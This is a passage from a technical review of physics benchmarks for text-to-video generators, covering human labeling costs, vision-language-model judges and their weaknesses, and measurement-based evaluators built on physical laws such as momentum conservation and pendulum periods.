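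More demanding methods cost even more. If the frame-counting form for the colliding carts takes five minutes per clip, 2,520 labels take 210 hours and cost $3,780 at $18 an hour. Zhang and colleagues don't report their experts' pay or time per clip. At WorldLens's 128 seconds each, 33,000 viewings would take about 1,170 hours and cost about $21,000 at the same rate. But 128 seconds seems short for viewing in slow motion and writing explanations, and people with science degrees may well expect higher pay.

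Generating the clips also takes time, which varies far more than labeling time does. In 2025, Sora and Pika took about 30 seconds per clip through their websites and Kling about four minutes, according to T2VPhysBench. Running open models is much slower, and Gu and colleagues report 40 minutes per clip for Hunyuan and an hour for Wan 2.1. At an hour each, the 1,050 clips of PhyWorldBench would take 44 days on one machine, and the 9,120 clips per generator in the last row of the table would take more than a year.

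Using faster settings to generate videos risks distorting a benchmark's results. Gu and colleagues found that raising the number of generation steps in Open-Sora from 50 to 200 markedly improved its physics, so a benchmark that uses fewer steps may underestimate the model. For closed generators, the limit is usually price or access. Bansal and colleagues made 394 clips with Luma's Ray2 instead of 590 because their budget for the paid interface was limited.

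### Paying again for each new version

A benchmark's prompts can be reused for years, but its human labels apply only to the generator versions that were scored. When T2VPhysBench appeared in May 2025, Kling had already gone through versions 1.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0 since its release in 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested version 2.5 in a March 2026 paper. By October 2026, only one of T2VPhysBench's ten models, Wan 2.1, was among the six text-to-video models in PVBench.

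Labels for an old version of a model don't apply to the new one, so each release needs a full set of new clips and labels. At 760 clips and three raters, that is 2,280 labels, or $580 to $1,460 in rater pay. If ten companies each released two versions a year, keeping the ranking current would cost $11,600 to $29,200 a year, not counting the cost of generating the clips.

The new labels also have to be comparable with the old ones. The original raters may have left, or become stricter after seeing better clips. The builder can check for a shift in scoring by mixing some old clips into each new round without telling the raters. If the old clips now score lower, the current raters are stricter, and the builder can adjust for it. Re-rating 100 old clips with three raters adds 300 labels to every round.

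### What the cheaper designs give up

Using one rater per clip instead of three cuts the labels by two-thirds but, as the arithmetic above shows, loses much less than two-thirds of the information about a generator's average score. However, builders can no longer trust the score of any single clip, which matters if they want to publish examples of failures or test a proxy clip by clip. They also can't measure agreement between raters unless some clips get a second rater, so they might have two or three people score a random fifth of the clips.

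The most efficient number of raters per clip depends on the price of a clip. If a clip costs c times as much as one rating, that number is about √(c × 0.55/0.45), using the noise figures from PVBench. The usual three raters are efficient when a clip costs about seven times as much as a rating, or a little under two dollars at VideoPhy-2's 25 cents per rating. When clips are nearly free, one rater per clip is better.

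For a builder interested in particular laws, the best way to use a limited number of labels is to test fewer laws. Four laws with 21 prompts each take the same 2,520 labels as twelve laws with seven prompts each, and narrow the interval for each law from ±0.37 to ±0.21. The benchmark then covers less, which can distort the overall score. Conservation laws were the hardest group in T2VPhysBench, so dropping them would raise almost every generator's average even if no generator had improved.

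Raters can also score one clip on several laws. In PhyGround, Lin and colleagues had raters score each clip on two to four applicable laws. The benchmark has only 250 prompts for 13 laws, but its label counts imply an average of about 66 prompts per law. This reduces the number of clips needed, though each law still needs its own labels. The scores for a clip are also not independent, since a badly broken video can lower all of them.

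*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* also suggests saving labels by concentrating them on the items where the systems differ most. For two video generators, that means skipping prompts on which both clips are obviously fine or both are obviously broken. This makes it easier to tell which generator is better, but the scored prompts no longer represent the whole set, so their average isn't the overall pass rate unless the builder reweights it. The builder must also find the differing prompts before labeling, and using an automated score to do so can introduce errors.

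Crowd workers save less money than one might expect, since Bansal and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both paid theirs $18 an hour. But a large crowd can finish quickly, and no single person's habits dominate. VideoPhy-2's twelve workers each handled about 1,700 clips, which takes about 24 hours even at 51 seconds a clip, while PhyGround's 459 annotators averaged 12.6 clips. After filtering out poor annotations, Lin and colleagues repeatedly split the rest in half and found that the two halves ranked the eight generators almost identically, with Spearman correlations above 0.90.

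That result supports the overall ranking, but it is weaker support for the scores on single laws, where each half has far fewer labels. Comparing the halves also would not reveal mistaken beliefs about physics that both share. In a large crowd, every rater has to learn the task. If consent and training take ten minutes per person, 459 people would need about 76 hours, roughly twice as long as all the labeling in T2VPhysBench's stated design would take at 51 seconds per label.

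## Using vision-language models as judges

T2VPhysBench calls for an automated proxy for human scoring, and most people who build one use a vision-language model (VLM) as the judge. A VLM can score every clip from every new release without taking up a rater's time. How closely its scores match human ones depends on the wording of the question, the kind of clip and any extra training on human labels.

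### From frames to a number

A judge rarely receives the whole clip. Milkey and colleagues generated robot clips of about 121 frames, or five seconds, and gave most of their judges eight frames, evenly spaced 0.71 seconds apart from the first to the last. Suppose the red ball in the pool shot starts moving two frames before the white ball reaches it. The fault lasts 0.08 seconds, so there is about a 12% chance that one of the eight frames shows it. The 60% clip is easier to judge in principle. The balls roll at fairly steady speeds before and after contact, so eight frames may show enough positions to work out both speeds, but the judge would still have to locate the balls and do the arithmetic.

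The program sends the frames with a question that allows only a few answers, such as a digit from 1 to 4. A VLM writes its reply in small units of text called tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose that for one clip the four digits have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and the other 0.20 goes to text that isn't an allowed answer. The program can then take a weighted average of the four ratings:

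(0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.40 × 4) / 0.80 = 3.25.

A judge that printed only its most likely digit would give this clip a 4, the same score it would give a clip for which 4 had a probability of 0.95. The weighted average gives the two clips different scores, which matters for AUC and correlation.

A builder can also combine several judges. Milkey and colleagues converted each model's scores to ranks across all 439 clips and averaged the ranks over ten models, so that a model with unusually high scores didn't have more influence on the result than the others.

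### One question about the whole clip

The simplest design is zero-shot, which means asking a general-purpose model without training it on the task. Gu and colleagues tried this with four models on PhyWorldBench clips, and all four had physics AUCs between 0.60 and 0.62, not far above chance. The models tended to explain away impossible events. Gu and colleagues suspected this was because the models were trained mostly on real footage, where everything that happens is physically possible.

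Gu and colleagues therefore changed the prompt to tell the model that the clip was AI-generated and to ask it to describe the objects, the event and other observations before giving a yes-or-no verdict. With OpenAI's GPT-o1 as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.75 for physics and from 0.75 to 0.80 for semantic adherence. Most of the physics gain came from telling the model that the clip was AI-generated. The physics AUC was 0.66 without that statement and 0.74 without the description.

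The warning didn't make the judge fail clips indiscriminately, since the share of physically correct clips it failed rose only from 17.2% to 18.6%.

The judge is still much too lenient to estimate a pass rate. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUC is the average of the share of good clips the judge passes and the share of bad clips it fails. If the 0.75 comes from such verdicts, the judge passed 81% of the good clips and failed 69% of the bad ones. At those rates, if a generator got the physics right in 25% of its clips, the judge would pass 44% of them, and more than half of those would be faulty.

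Zhang and colleagues gave ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, no such warning and simply asked whether the behavior in the video appeared physically realistic. The models judged the same kind of mix of real and faulty clips as the untrained viewers, and the team again scored the models with Youden's J.

| | Third-person clips | First-person clips |
|---|---|---|
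| J, best VLM judge | 19.1% | 9.8% |
| J, untrained viewers | 24.9% to 37.1% | 48.4% to 61.8% |
| Correct answers, best VLM judge | 60% | 55% |
| Correct answers, untrained viewers | 62% to 69% | 74% to 81% |

The judges accepted most of the faulty clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74% of the faulty third-person clips and about 90% of the first-person ones. On first-person clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, human viewers had a J of 58.5%, while Gemini 3.0 Pro's J did not exceed 5.6% at any of three frame rates.

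On Veo's third-person clips, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had almost no ability to spot faults in gentle or slow scenes and did somewhat better when the motion was violent or fast. Such judges might help screen for gross failures but would be little use for subtle ones.

### Naming the errors to look for

Milkey and colleagues showed that part of the problem is the question put to the judge. In their standard version, they asked how physically plausible the clip was and whether things behaved as they would in the real world. In the revised version, they asked the judge to count only physics errors and listed them: objects that pass through each other, appear or vanish, float without support, change shape impossibly, or move with nothing touching them. They also told it to ignore whether the robot succeeded and how much motion there was.

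On the 320 clips from ordinary prompts, the AUC of Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.55 to 0.75 and that of InternVL3-14B from 0.51 to 0.71. The mean over ten models rose from 0.53 to 0.64. The change did not help Gemma-3-12B, which fell from 0.61 to 0.59, or Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which stayed at 0.53.

The new question differs from the old one in both its list of errors and its instruction to ignore motion, so the experiment can't show which was responsible for the result. The instruction could matter a good deal on these clips. People had rated MAGI's nearly still clips the most plausible, so a judge that marked clips down for stillness would have got many of them wrong.

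The gain was smaller outside robotics. When Milkey and colleagues asked both questions about 926 clips from VideoPhy-2, Qwen3-VL-32B's AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.720, and those of two smaller Qwen models rose by 0.04 and 0.07. The team had dropped the clips that people rated 3 out of 5, which are probably the hardest to classify, so AUCs on a complete set would be lower.

Next, the team asked the judges which kind of error a clip contained. Each judge chose among eight descriptions of failures and a "no physics problem" option, in shuffled order. This gives two results for each family of physics, such as friction or momentum:

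- **Detection** is telling clips with that kind of fault from clips with no fault. The best judge's AUC was between 0.56 and 0.84, depending on the family.
- **Attribution** is telling clips with that kind of fault from clips with some other fault. The mean AUC over the ten judges was only 0.53 to 0.58 for most families.

Fluids were the exception, with an attribution AUC of 0.82. This may be because a judge can get most fluid cases right by noticing that the scene contains a liquid, without working out what is wrong with the liquid's behavior.

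The attribution test is hard because raters gave more than one label to 66% of the faulty clips, while the judge could pick only one answer. Even so, a builder can't get separate scores for momentum and friction by asking one of these judges what went wrong.

The judges did no better on hidden properties, such as tea being as thick as molasses. Their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.62, even though the question included the property and what should happen if the clip respected it.

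### Breaking the question into parts

Narrower questions might be easier for a judge to answer. PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws, comes with a judge, PhyGenEval, which checks first whether the expected phenomenon appears, then whether the events happen in the right order, and finally whether the whole clip looks natural.

*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matches its questions to the scene. It tests interactive world models, which are generators that a user steers over several turns. The judge answers one general question about physics and cause and effect, with instructions not to penalise camera movement, fantasy elements or the change the user asked for. For 50 test cases, a model also reads the scene description and picks which of seven phenomena apply, such as collisions, wind or tracks in soft ground. The judge then scores each of these separately from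 0 to 3.

The team checked the chosen phenomena by hand and used the same ones for every generator. This avoids the problem with VideoPhy-2's rules, which depend on what each clip shows. Most generators scored close to the maximum on reflections and lighting, which could mean that they handle light well or that the judge is lenient about it. Untrained viewers were also less sensitive to faults in optics, so their scores might not show which is true.

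Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Question Scene Graph*, took the idea further. Their method, PQSG, has a VLM turn the prompt into a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, actions and physics, and link each question to the ones it depends on. For the prompt about two carts, the questions might be:

1. Object: are there two identical carts on a track?
2. Action: does the left-hand cart reach the other one and latch onto it?
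3. Physics: does the right-hand cart stay still until the other touches it?
4. Physics: does the joined pair move off at about half the first cart's speed?

A VLM answers each question in free text, and a second step reduces the reply to yes or no. If the answer is no, the program also marks every question that depends on it as no, without running the VLM on it. The score is the share of yes answers. A clip in which the carts join but leave at 70% of the original speed should get three out of four, and a clip in which they never meet gets one.

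The second clip's physics score is 0 out of 2, even though it may contain no physical errors. PQSG's physics score therefore partly measures semantic adherence, as does the lowest level of T2VPhysBench's scale. A benchmark builder could fix this by marking the dependent questions "not tested" and excluding them from the physics average.

To compare PQSG with other judges, the team generated 195 clips with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan 2.1 from prompts that already existed for testing physics. Eight people rated the clips from 1 to 5 on objects, actions, physics and overall quality. The correlations with the overall rating were:

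| Judge | Design | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PQSG with GPT-5.5 | Graph of questions | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One question, scored 1 to 5 | 0.38 |
| VideoPhy-2-AutoEval | Trained on human labels | 0.35 |
| PhyGenEval | Staged questions | 0.27 |

None of the four judges agrees with people more than moderately. With 195 clips, the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from about 0.36 to 0.58, so PQSG's lead over a single question is tentative. The overall rating is a reasonable stand-in for a physics rating because it correlated at 0.85 with the same people's physics ratings.

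Pothiraj and colleagues also measured where PQSG goes wrong, and found that it has more trouble answering questions than writing them. For 20 prompts, at least 92% of the machine-written questions matched something that people had asked, and the machine-written set covered at least 95% of the human questions. The team also collected human answers to 444 questions about 30 clips. GPT-5.5 agreed with 88% of the answers about objects, 63% of those about actions and 65% of those about physics. The paper describes the accuracy on actions as high, but it is slightly lower than the accuracy on physics, and a coin toss would get 50%.

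When people answered the questions in place of GPT-5.5, the correlation with the overall rating rose from 0.48 to 0.80. The 0.80 seems to be based on the same 30 clips, in which case its interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The correlation between the physics answers and the physics ratings rose less, from 0.48 to 0.57. So a checklist that people fill in agrees fairly well with their overall ratings, but less closely with their physics ratings.

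Another worry with model-written questions is that, if the same model writes down the expected physics and then judges the clip, it may take the same shortcut in both steps. *PhyMetric* (2026), which also scores clips through questions about the scene, has one model write the physics notes and a different one use them. If the notes still improve the second model's judgments, they contain something more general than the first model's habits. This is a sensible check, but it can't detect a mistake that both models make. For example, both might expect the water level to stay the same when ice with a stone inside melts, although it actually falls.

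*PhyMetric* also collects answers from 50 people with graduate-level science or engineering backgrounds and treats the accuracy of their majority answer as a ceiling for any automatic judge on ambiguous clips. That ceiling makes sense when a clip doesn't show enough to decide, but not for the 60% pool clip, which most people would pass even though the footage contains the evidence against it.

### Training a judge on human labels

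Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on examples of a particular task, in this case clips with human scores. Bansal and colleagues, the VideoPhy team, did this twice, first to make a judge called VideoCon-Physics. They then trained that judge further on 50,000 human annotations to make VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, which has seven billion parameters, small for a current model. The newer judge predicts a clip's semantic adherence score, its physics score and whether it follows a given physical rule.

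On prompts it had not trained on, AutoEval's correlation with human physics scores was 236% higher than that of Gemini-2.0-Flash-Exp. The percentage makes the improvement look larger than it is because Gemini's correlation was very low. Pothiraj and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 for AutoEval on 100 VideoPhy-2 clips. If it was about the same in the original test, Gemini's was only about 0.13. Adding PQSG raised AutoEval's correlation on the 100 clips to 0.50.

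WBench also has a fine-tuned judge for what its designers call visual plausibility. Three trained raters scored each of about 6,000 clips from 1 to 5, and the team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict their average. The model receives two frames per second and rates the clip as Perfect, Good, Fair, Poor or Bad. Its score is an average weighted by the probabilities of these five words, as in the worked example above, and training reduces the squared difference between this score and the raters' average.

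Ying and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 with human labels, by far the highest for any judge discussed here. Human averages contain noise, so even a perfect judge can't correlate with them at more than the square root of their intraclass correlation (ICC). For some sets of raters, that limit is below 0.92. By PVBench's agreement figures, for example, the average of three raters has an ICC of about 0.71, which limits the correlation to about 0.84.

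A correlation of 0.92 requires an ICC of at least 0.85. The raters may have agreed more closely than PVBench's did, or the clips may have varied more in quality. The figure may also include clips from the training set, since there is no mention of a separate test set in the account of the training. The question covers overall appearance as well as physics, so some of the agreement may be about picture quality.

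A fairer test of a fine-tuned judge uses clips from a source other than its training data. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) is one such test. The team tested 29 existing judges on 800 clips from ten generators, showing robot grippers, robot hands and human hands handling objects. One person scored each clip from 1 to 5 on physics and on following the instruction, a second person reviewed the scores, and an expert settled the final label.

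Judges trained on other kinds of video did badly. The team also trained its own judge, RoboJudge-9B, and ran the opposite test by trying it on VideoPhy-2.

| Judge | Correlation on its own kind of clips | Correlation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPhy-2-AutoEval | 0.42 | 0.15 on robot and hand clips |
| WBench scorer | 0.92 | 0.41 on robot and hand clips |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.65 | 0.35 on VideoPhy-2 clips |

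All three judges agreed much less with human scores on unfamiliar clips. The judge that Lin and colleagues trained for PhyGround reached a correlation of 0.42 on the robot and hand clips. Anyone building a benchmark with new kinds of prompts therefore can't rely on the correlation that a judge's developers report.

Large general models did better than these specialists, but they were weaker on physics than on instructions. The best of them on physics, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a correlation of 0.61. GPT-5.5 had 0.49 on physics and 0.73 on whether the clip followed the instruction. Newer versions have not always been better on physics. GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2 (0.50), while Gemini 3.7 Flash improved slightly on Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.59).

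A model's scores can correlate well with human scores and still often differ from them. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same physics score as the human label for only 24.5% of clips, compared with 20% for random guessing. Seed-2.1-Lite, a ByteDance model, had a slightly lower correlation of 0.59 but matched 38.5% of the labels, with less than half the mean squared error.

Ma and colleagues trained RoboJudge-9B on about 12,000 clips, starting from a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three commercial VLMs drafted the scores and people corrected them, which is cheaper than scoring from scratch but may leave some of the VLMs' biases in the training labels. People wrote the test labels without drafts, which avoids this problem. A second stage of training rewarded the model only when its score exactly matched the human score.

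Training raised the correlation on physics from 0.38 to 0.65, only slightly above that of Gemini 3.7 Flash. The team reported statistically robust gains for following instructions and for the two scores combined, but not for physics alone. Across both scales, RoboJudge-9B gave the exact human score 47% of the time, while the team's human annotators matched each other 53% of the time in their last practice round. The comparison is rough because the clips were different, but it suggests that a judge trained on one kind of clip can come fairly close to a single trained person on that kind.

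Training on robot clips also helped a little on the Physion-Eval clips. J rose from 5.6% to 10.5% after the first stage, then fell to 9.3% after the second.

### Why judges miss faults

Giving the judges more frames has helped little, although too few frames must account for some of the missed brief faults. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro one, five and ten frames per second, and its J on Kling's third-person clips fell from 13.7% to 10.5% and then 8.1%. GPT-5.2 stayed between 1.5% and 3.2% with 12, 24 or 48 frames. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's overall correlation was 0.62 at two, four and eight frames per second. Only the small Qwen model improved, from 0.36 to 0.40, and it stopped improving at four frames per second.

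Small changes in J can easily be due to chance. With 300 real and 300 faulty clips and a judge that accepts about 95% of both, the standard error of J is nearly two points. In both studies, however, every judge fell far short of the human viewers at every frame rate tested.

The choice of which frames to send also matters little. Milkey and colleagues repeated their test with the eight frames shifted by one-third and then two-thirds of the gap between frames. The AUCs typically varied by 0.02 or less on the clips from ordinary prompts.

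Longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem either. When Zhang and colleagues turned on extended reasoning for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, J rose by at most two points. They suggest that the reasoning works mainly on text, so it can't recover details lost when the model processed the images. This would also explain why extra frames don't help, although neither experiment tests it directly.

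The second likely cause is a bias towards answering "realistic" or "yes". The best evidence is that Gu and colleagues got better judgments when they told the judge that a clip was AI-generated, although the frames were the same. Pothiraj and colleagues give an example in which smoke from burning paper shoots out sideways like a flare. GPT-5 described the smoke as rising with a slight sideways drift, as smoke normally does, and answered yes to questions that people had answered no.

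Ma and colleagues found similar errors in their robot clips. GPT-5.5 failed to notice extra hands and duplicate stickers. VideoScore2, a judge trained to rate generated video, rated a task as completed although the refrigerator door stayed closed. Qwen3-VL-32B reported that a bottle had landed on its target when the bottle was beside the target. In the last two cases, the judge's answer matches the instruction better than it matches the footage.

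Judges also give explanations that the clip doesn't support. For Zhang and colleagues' clip of melting ice, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the two faults that people had logged, reported a shadow artifact that isn't in the clip, and gave the wrong time. In the clip where a press flattens basketballs, people placed the fault between 2.7 and 5.8 seconds. Gemini 3.0 Pro placed it between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds and described the balls as liquefying.

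A yes-or-no score would count the judge's answer on the basketball clip as correct, because the judge was right that something was wrong. Accuracy on verdicts can therefore overstate how well a judge detects faults. Benchmark builders also shouldn't publish a judge's explanations as diagnoses, or use them to decide which physical law a clip breaks, without having people check a sample.

*Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) adds two more weaknesses, sensitivity to the order of the options and unstable scores. Developers usually respond by pushing every judge towards one shared rubric. The paper objects that this treats disagreement as noise, when it could show what each model can score reliably. The PhysicsLENS results give this idea some support, since the same change of wording raised one model's AUC by 0.20 and lowered another's by 0.02. Builders should therefore use clips that people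 have already scored to choose the wording for each judge separately, and do so again whenever the judge's underlying model changes.

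## Measuring the motion in the video instead of judging it

Benchmark builders can use a measurement-based evaluator instead of a VLM judge. It compares the motion in a clip with a film of the same event or with the motion an equation predicts.

### Comparing a clip with a film

For Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each from three angles for eight seconds. A generator receives a text description and either the first three seconds of film or only the frame at the three-second mark, and has to produce the next five seconds.

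*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audits the benchmark and explains how it scores a clip. A program marks the pixels that change between neighbouring frames in the real film and the generated clip. It then measures the overlap by dividing the area marked in both by the area marked in either. One score ignores time and compares only where things moved, another compares frame by frame, and a third gives more weight to places with more movement. A fourth is the squared difference between the pixels themselves. Two runs of the same experiment never match exactly, so the benchmark includes two takes of each and uses the match between them as the ceiling.

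All four scores measure resemblance to one recording. Suppose the recording shows the pool shot, and the generated white ball rolls 10% slower than the filmed one. By the time the filmed ball has travelled ten times its own width, the generated ball is a full width behind, and the two no longer overlap. The generated collision could conserve momentum and still score badly frame by frame. The score that ignores time can be too lenient, because a ball that follows the right path at the wrong speed can cover nearly the same pixels.

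The problem is worse when the generator receives only a still frame and has to guess the speeds. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, gave the generator MAGI-1 either a still frame or three seconds of video, and used the same automated rule to pick the best of 16 attempts at each scene. MAGI-1 scored 38.6 out of 100 with the still frame and 64.5 with the video. Video shows more than speed, but having to guess the speeds probably explains much of the gap.

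Rädsch and colleagues found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment, such as a rotating apparatus. Twenty had both faults, so 108 (55%) were faulty, although the abstract gives 57.6%. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating how fast. HunyuanVideo-1.5 made the ball stop before it reached the duck, which a slow ball could do. In the new prompt, the ball hits the duck.

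The team rewrote the prompts, removed unrelated movement from the reference films and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. They then compared six generators under both versions. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third and P-Video from fourth to last, and four of the fifteen pairs of generators swapped order (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.46). Repeated sets of clips scored under the same version gave almost the same ranking, so chance doesn't explain the change. The new prompts and cleaned films caused it, while the new scoring formula didn't affect the order. Removing the unrelated movement lowered every generator's score, and Wan 2.2's the most, so part of its lead had come from something other than physics.

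Rädsch and colleagues also report that Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, under the same product name. A builder who tests a closed generator should therefore record the date as well as the version.

### Two laws that need no units

An equation is a better reference than a film if the clip's unknown length scale and frame rate cancel out of it.

Take a ball thrown at speed u and angle θ that lands at the height it started from. Its upward speed is u sin θ, so it rises for a time u sin θ / g and reaches a height

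H = u² sin²θ / 2g.

It stays in the air for twice that time and moves sideways at u cos θ, so its range is

R = 2u² sin θ cos θ / g.

Dividing H by R gives tan θ / 4, which is 1/4 at 45°. This ratio does not depend on the launch speed, the strength of gravity or the frame rate. It does not depend on the length scale either, so H and R can both be measured in pixels.

For a pendulum on a string of length L, gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with an acceleration of g sin θ, which is close to gθ for small swings. The bob's distance along the arc is Lθ, so the angle obeys θ″ = −(g/L)θ. The solution repeats with period T = 2π√(L/g). For two pendulums in the same scene, g cancels:

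(T₁/T₂)² = L₁/L₂.

The periods can be measured in frames and the lengths in pixels. If one string is twice as long as the other, its bob should take 1.41 times as long to complete a swing.

Both tests rely on assumptions about the scene. The throw test assumes a side-on camera, negligible air resistance and a launch at exactly 45°. If the generated ball launches at 50° and then follows gravity perfectly, H/R is 0.298, and a program that expects 0.25 wrongly records an error. A benchmark builder can avoid this by measuring the launch angle in the clip and comparing H/R with tan θ / 4.

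Two other benchmarks use tests without units. *Principia*, by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, compares pairs of objects, as with the two blocks on identical ramps. *Morpheus*, by Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues, tests conservation laws. Both give the generator filmed scenes to start from but take the correct answer from an equation. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs and classes both as confined to mechanics.

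Comparing two objects has an advantage over comparing one object at two moments. If a generated clip speeds up halfway through, a single pendulum's later swings will look too quick, but two pendulums side by side will be affected equally.

### From a track to a score

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, by Gao and colleagues, includes the pendulum test. Here is how its evaluator would score a clip with strings of 100 and 200 pixels:

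1. Tracking programs follow the two bobs and return their positions in each frame.
2. The evaluator reads the periods from those positions. Suppose they are 24 frames for the short pendulum and 30 for the long one, which should have taken about 34.
3. It computes the residual, the relative gap between the measurement and the law. Here (24/30)² = 0.64 and the length ratio is 0.50, so e = 0.64/0.50 − 1 = 0.28.
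4. It converts the residual to a score with s = 1/(1 + |e|/a), where a is the error that halves the score. For this task a is 0.20, so s = 1/(1 + 1.4) = 0.42.

The task's second indicator rewards steady swings. If each pendulum's period varies by 3% from swing to swing, the clip scores 0.87 on that indicator, and averaging the two indicators gives a physics score of 64 out of 100. The final score weights physics at 85% and the temporal consistency of the picture at 15%. With full marks for consistency, the clip scores about 70 overall, although its pendulums deviate from the length law by 28%.

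The timing also has to be accurate. If the correct periods are 24 and 34 frames, misreading the shorter one as 25 produces a residual of 0.08 and cuts the first indicator to 0.71. Averaging over several swings reduces this error, so the clip has to be long enough to show them.

The same formula scores the 60% pool clip. For a collision between equal masses, the evaluator adds the speeds after contact, divides by the speed before and subtracts 1. This clip's residual is −0.40 and a is 0.10, so its physics score is 20 out of 100. With full marks for consistency, its final score is 32. None of the eight generators that Gao and colleagues tested averaged more than 26.06 on this task.

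### Forty staged experiments

Gao and colleagues built 40 such tasks, from falling balls and rolling spheres to refraction, melting ice and soap bubbles. Each task has a generated first frame and a prompt. Eight image-to-video generators made four clips per task, 1,280 in all. Seedance 2.5 had the highest average score, 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 at 54.89. CogVideoX1.5 came last at 18.81.

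Free fall shows how much measuring motion can add to a visual check. A body falling from rest covers 1, 3 and 5 units of distance in three successive equal intervals, so its total distance grows in the ratio 1:4:9. The evaluator checks those proportions and whether the speed rises evenly. Every free-fall clip passed the temporal consistency check, yet the average score across generators was only 26.61.

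To check the measurements, the team drew 480 animations of correct physics and ran the measurements on them. The animations scored 97.53 on average, which rules out gross errors in the code and formulas, at least for clean two-dimensional drawings. Generated clips are harder to track because they have blur, flicker and changing shapes. All the animations were correct, so the test doesn't show how low an incorrect one would score.

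Some tasks have such a wide error scale that a wrong clip would score very high. The scores below, calculated from the published formulas, are for each task's main indicator.

| Task | Error that halves the score | A faulty clip | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-mass collision | 10% of the momentum | 40% of the momentum disappears | 0.20 |
| Pendulums, one string twice as long | 20% | Both swing in step | 0.17 |
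| Reflection of a laser beam | 90° | The reflected beam is 30° off | 0.75 |
| Liquid levels in a U-tube | The full height of the frame | Levels differ by a tenth of the frame | 0.91 |
| Freezing water | 100% of the water's height | The ice doesn't expand at all | 0.92 |

The generators all scored between 93 and 99 on the U-tube task, which Gao and colleagues describe as broad success. Some of that success comes from the error scale. The U-tube task is one of five in their fifteen-task "easy" group whose main error scale is 1.0, although the residuals can hardly get that large. In another of the five, two blocks on a tilting board should start to slide together, but a clip in which neither block moves gets 0.7 on both indicators.

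The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the scales, and comparison with human rankings can't test most of them. When a task has a single indicator, changing the scale *a* stretches or squeezes the scores without reordering the clips, so agreement with raters stays the same while the average score changes. The benchmark's scores are therefore better for comparing generators on one task than for judging how close any generator is to real physics.

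### How well the measurements match people

Gao and colleagues compared their evaluator with people on the 917 pairs of clips that their raters could assess. The evaluator matched the reference rater's order on 51.6% of the pairs. A VLM judge, Qwen3.6-27B, given 24 frames, the prompt and the first frame, matched it on 43.4%, and human raters matched each other on 56.6%. On a separate set of 160 pairs that people compared side by side, the evaluator matched the majority verdict on 53.1% and the VLM on 45.6%.

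Measurement did better than this judge and came within five points of a second person. But the judge was asked only one direct question, and Milkey and colleagues greatly improved on that kind of prompt by listing the errors to look for, so the comparison is with a weak version of a model judge. The scoring rule, however, puts measurement at a disadvantage. It counts a pair that people rated equal as a miss unless the two automated scores are also equal, and measured scores are rarely equal except at zero.

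Chen and colleagues report a much wider gap in PVBench. Programs alone measure 17 of its 25 physical dimensions, a VLM scores four, and four use a combination. On the same dimensions, the Spearman correlation with people's scores was 0.84 for measured scores and 0.14 for scores that came directly from a VLM. The VLM gave full marks 73.7% of the time, so it couldn't rank most clips against each other. Across the whole physical layer, including the dimensions that rely on a VLM, the correlation was 0.772.

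These correlations pool clips from different dimensions, which raises them. The average automated score is 4.47 out of 5 for displacement and 1.27 for angular velocity. If people also tend to score displacement higher, the automated and human scores will correlate even if the program can't tell a good displacement clip from a bad one. The paper also gives a correlation for each dimension, based on 15 clips, and these average about 0.64. Among the dimensions that rely mainly on measurement, energy conservation has the highest correlation, at 0.825, which is still below the pooled 0.84.

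Pooling the dimensions may also explain some of the gap between measurement and the VLM, whose average scores barely differed across dimensions. Someone building a benchmark to test momentum needs the figure for momentum alone, which is 0.64. That figure comes from 15 clips, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Measurement fails on some dimensions, with correlations of 0.125 for object permanence, 0.240 for continuity of motion and 0.269 for whether the shadows in a scene agree with each other. A tracking program may lose an object that is still there, or start following something else. The four dimensions scored only by a VLM (materials, heat, magnetism and electricity, and changes such as melting) have correlations from 0.78 to 0.87. For materials and heat, the VLM works through a list of separate checks, so the low 0.14 may be partly due to how the team asked.

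### Settings that change the answer

Every measured score depends on settings that researchers choose. PVBench finds objects with SAM 3, a program that outlines whatever a text label names and assigns each outline a confidence. Chen and colleagues discard outlines below a minimum confidence. With the minimum at 0.10, the benchmark's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.601. The correlation fell to 0.132 when the minimum was raised to 0.50, and to 0.490 when it was lowered to 0.05.

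With the stricter setting, the share of clips that the program could score fell only from 84.3% to 79.8%. The setting therefore probably lowered the correlation mainly through clips that still received a score, perhaps because the program lost the object in some frames and measured a broken track. The correlation also ranged from 0.666 to 0.858 depending on a second setting, the minimum size of object to track.

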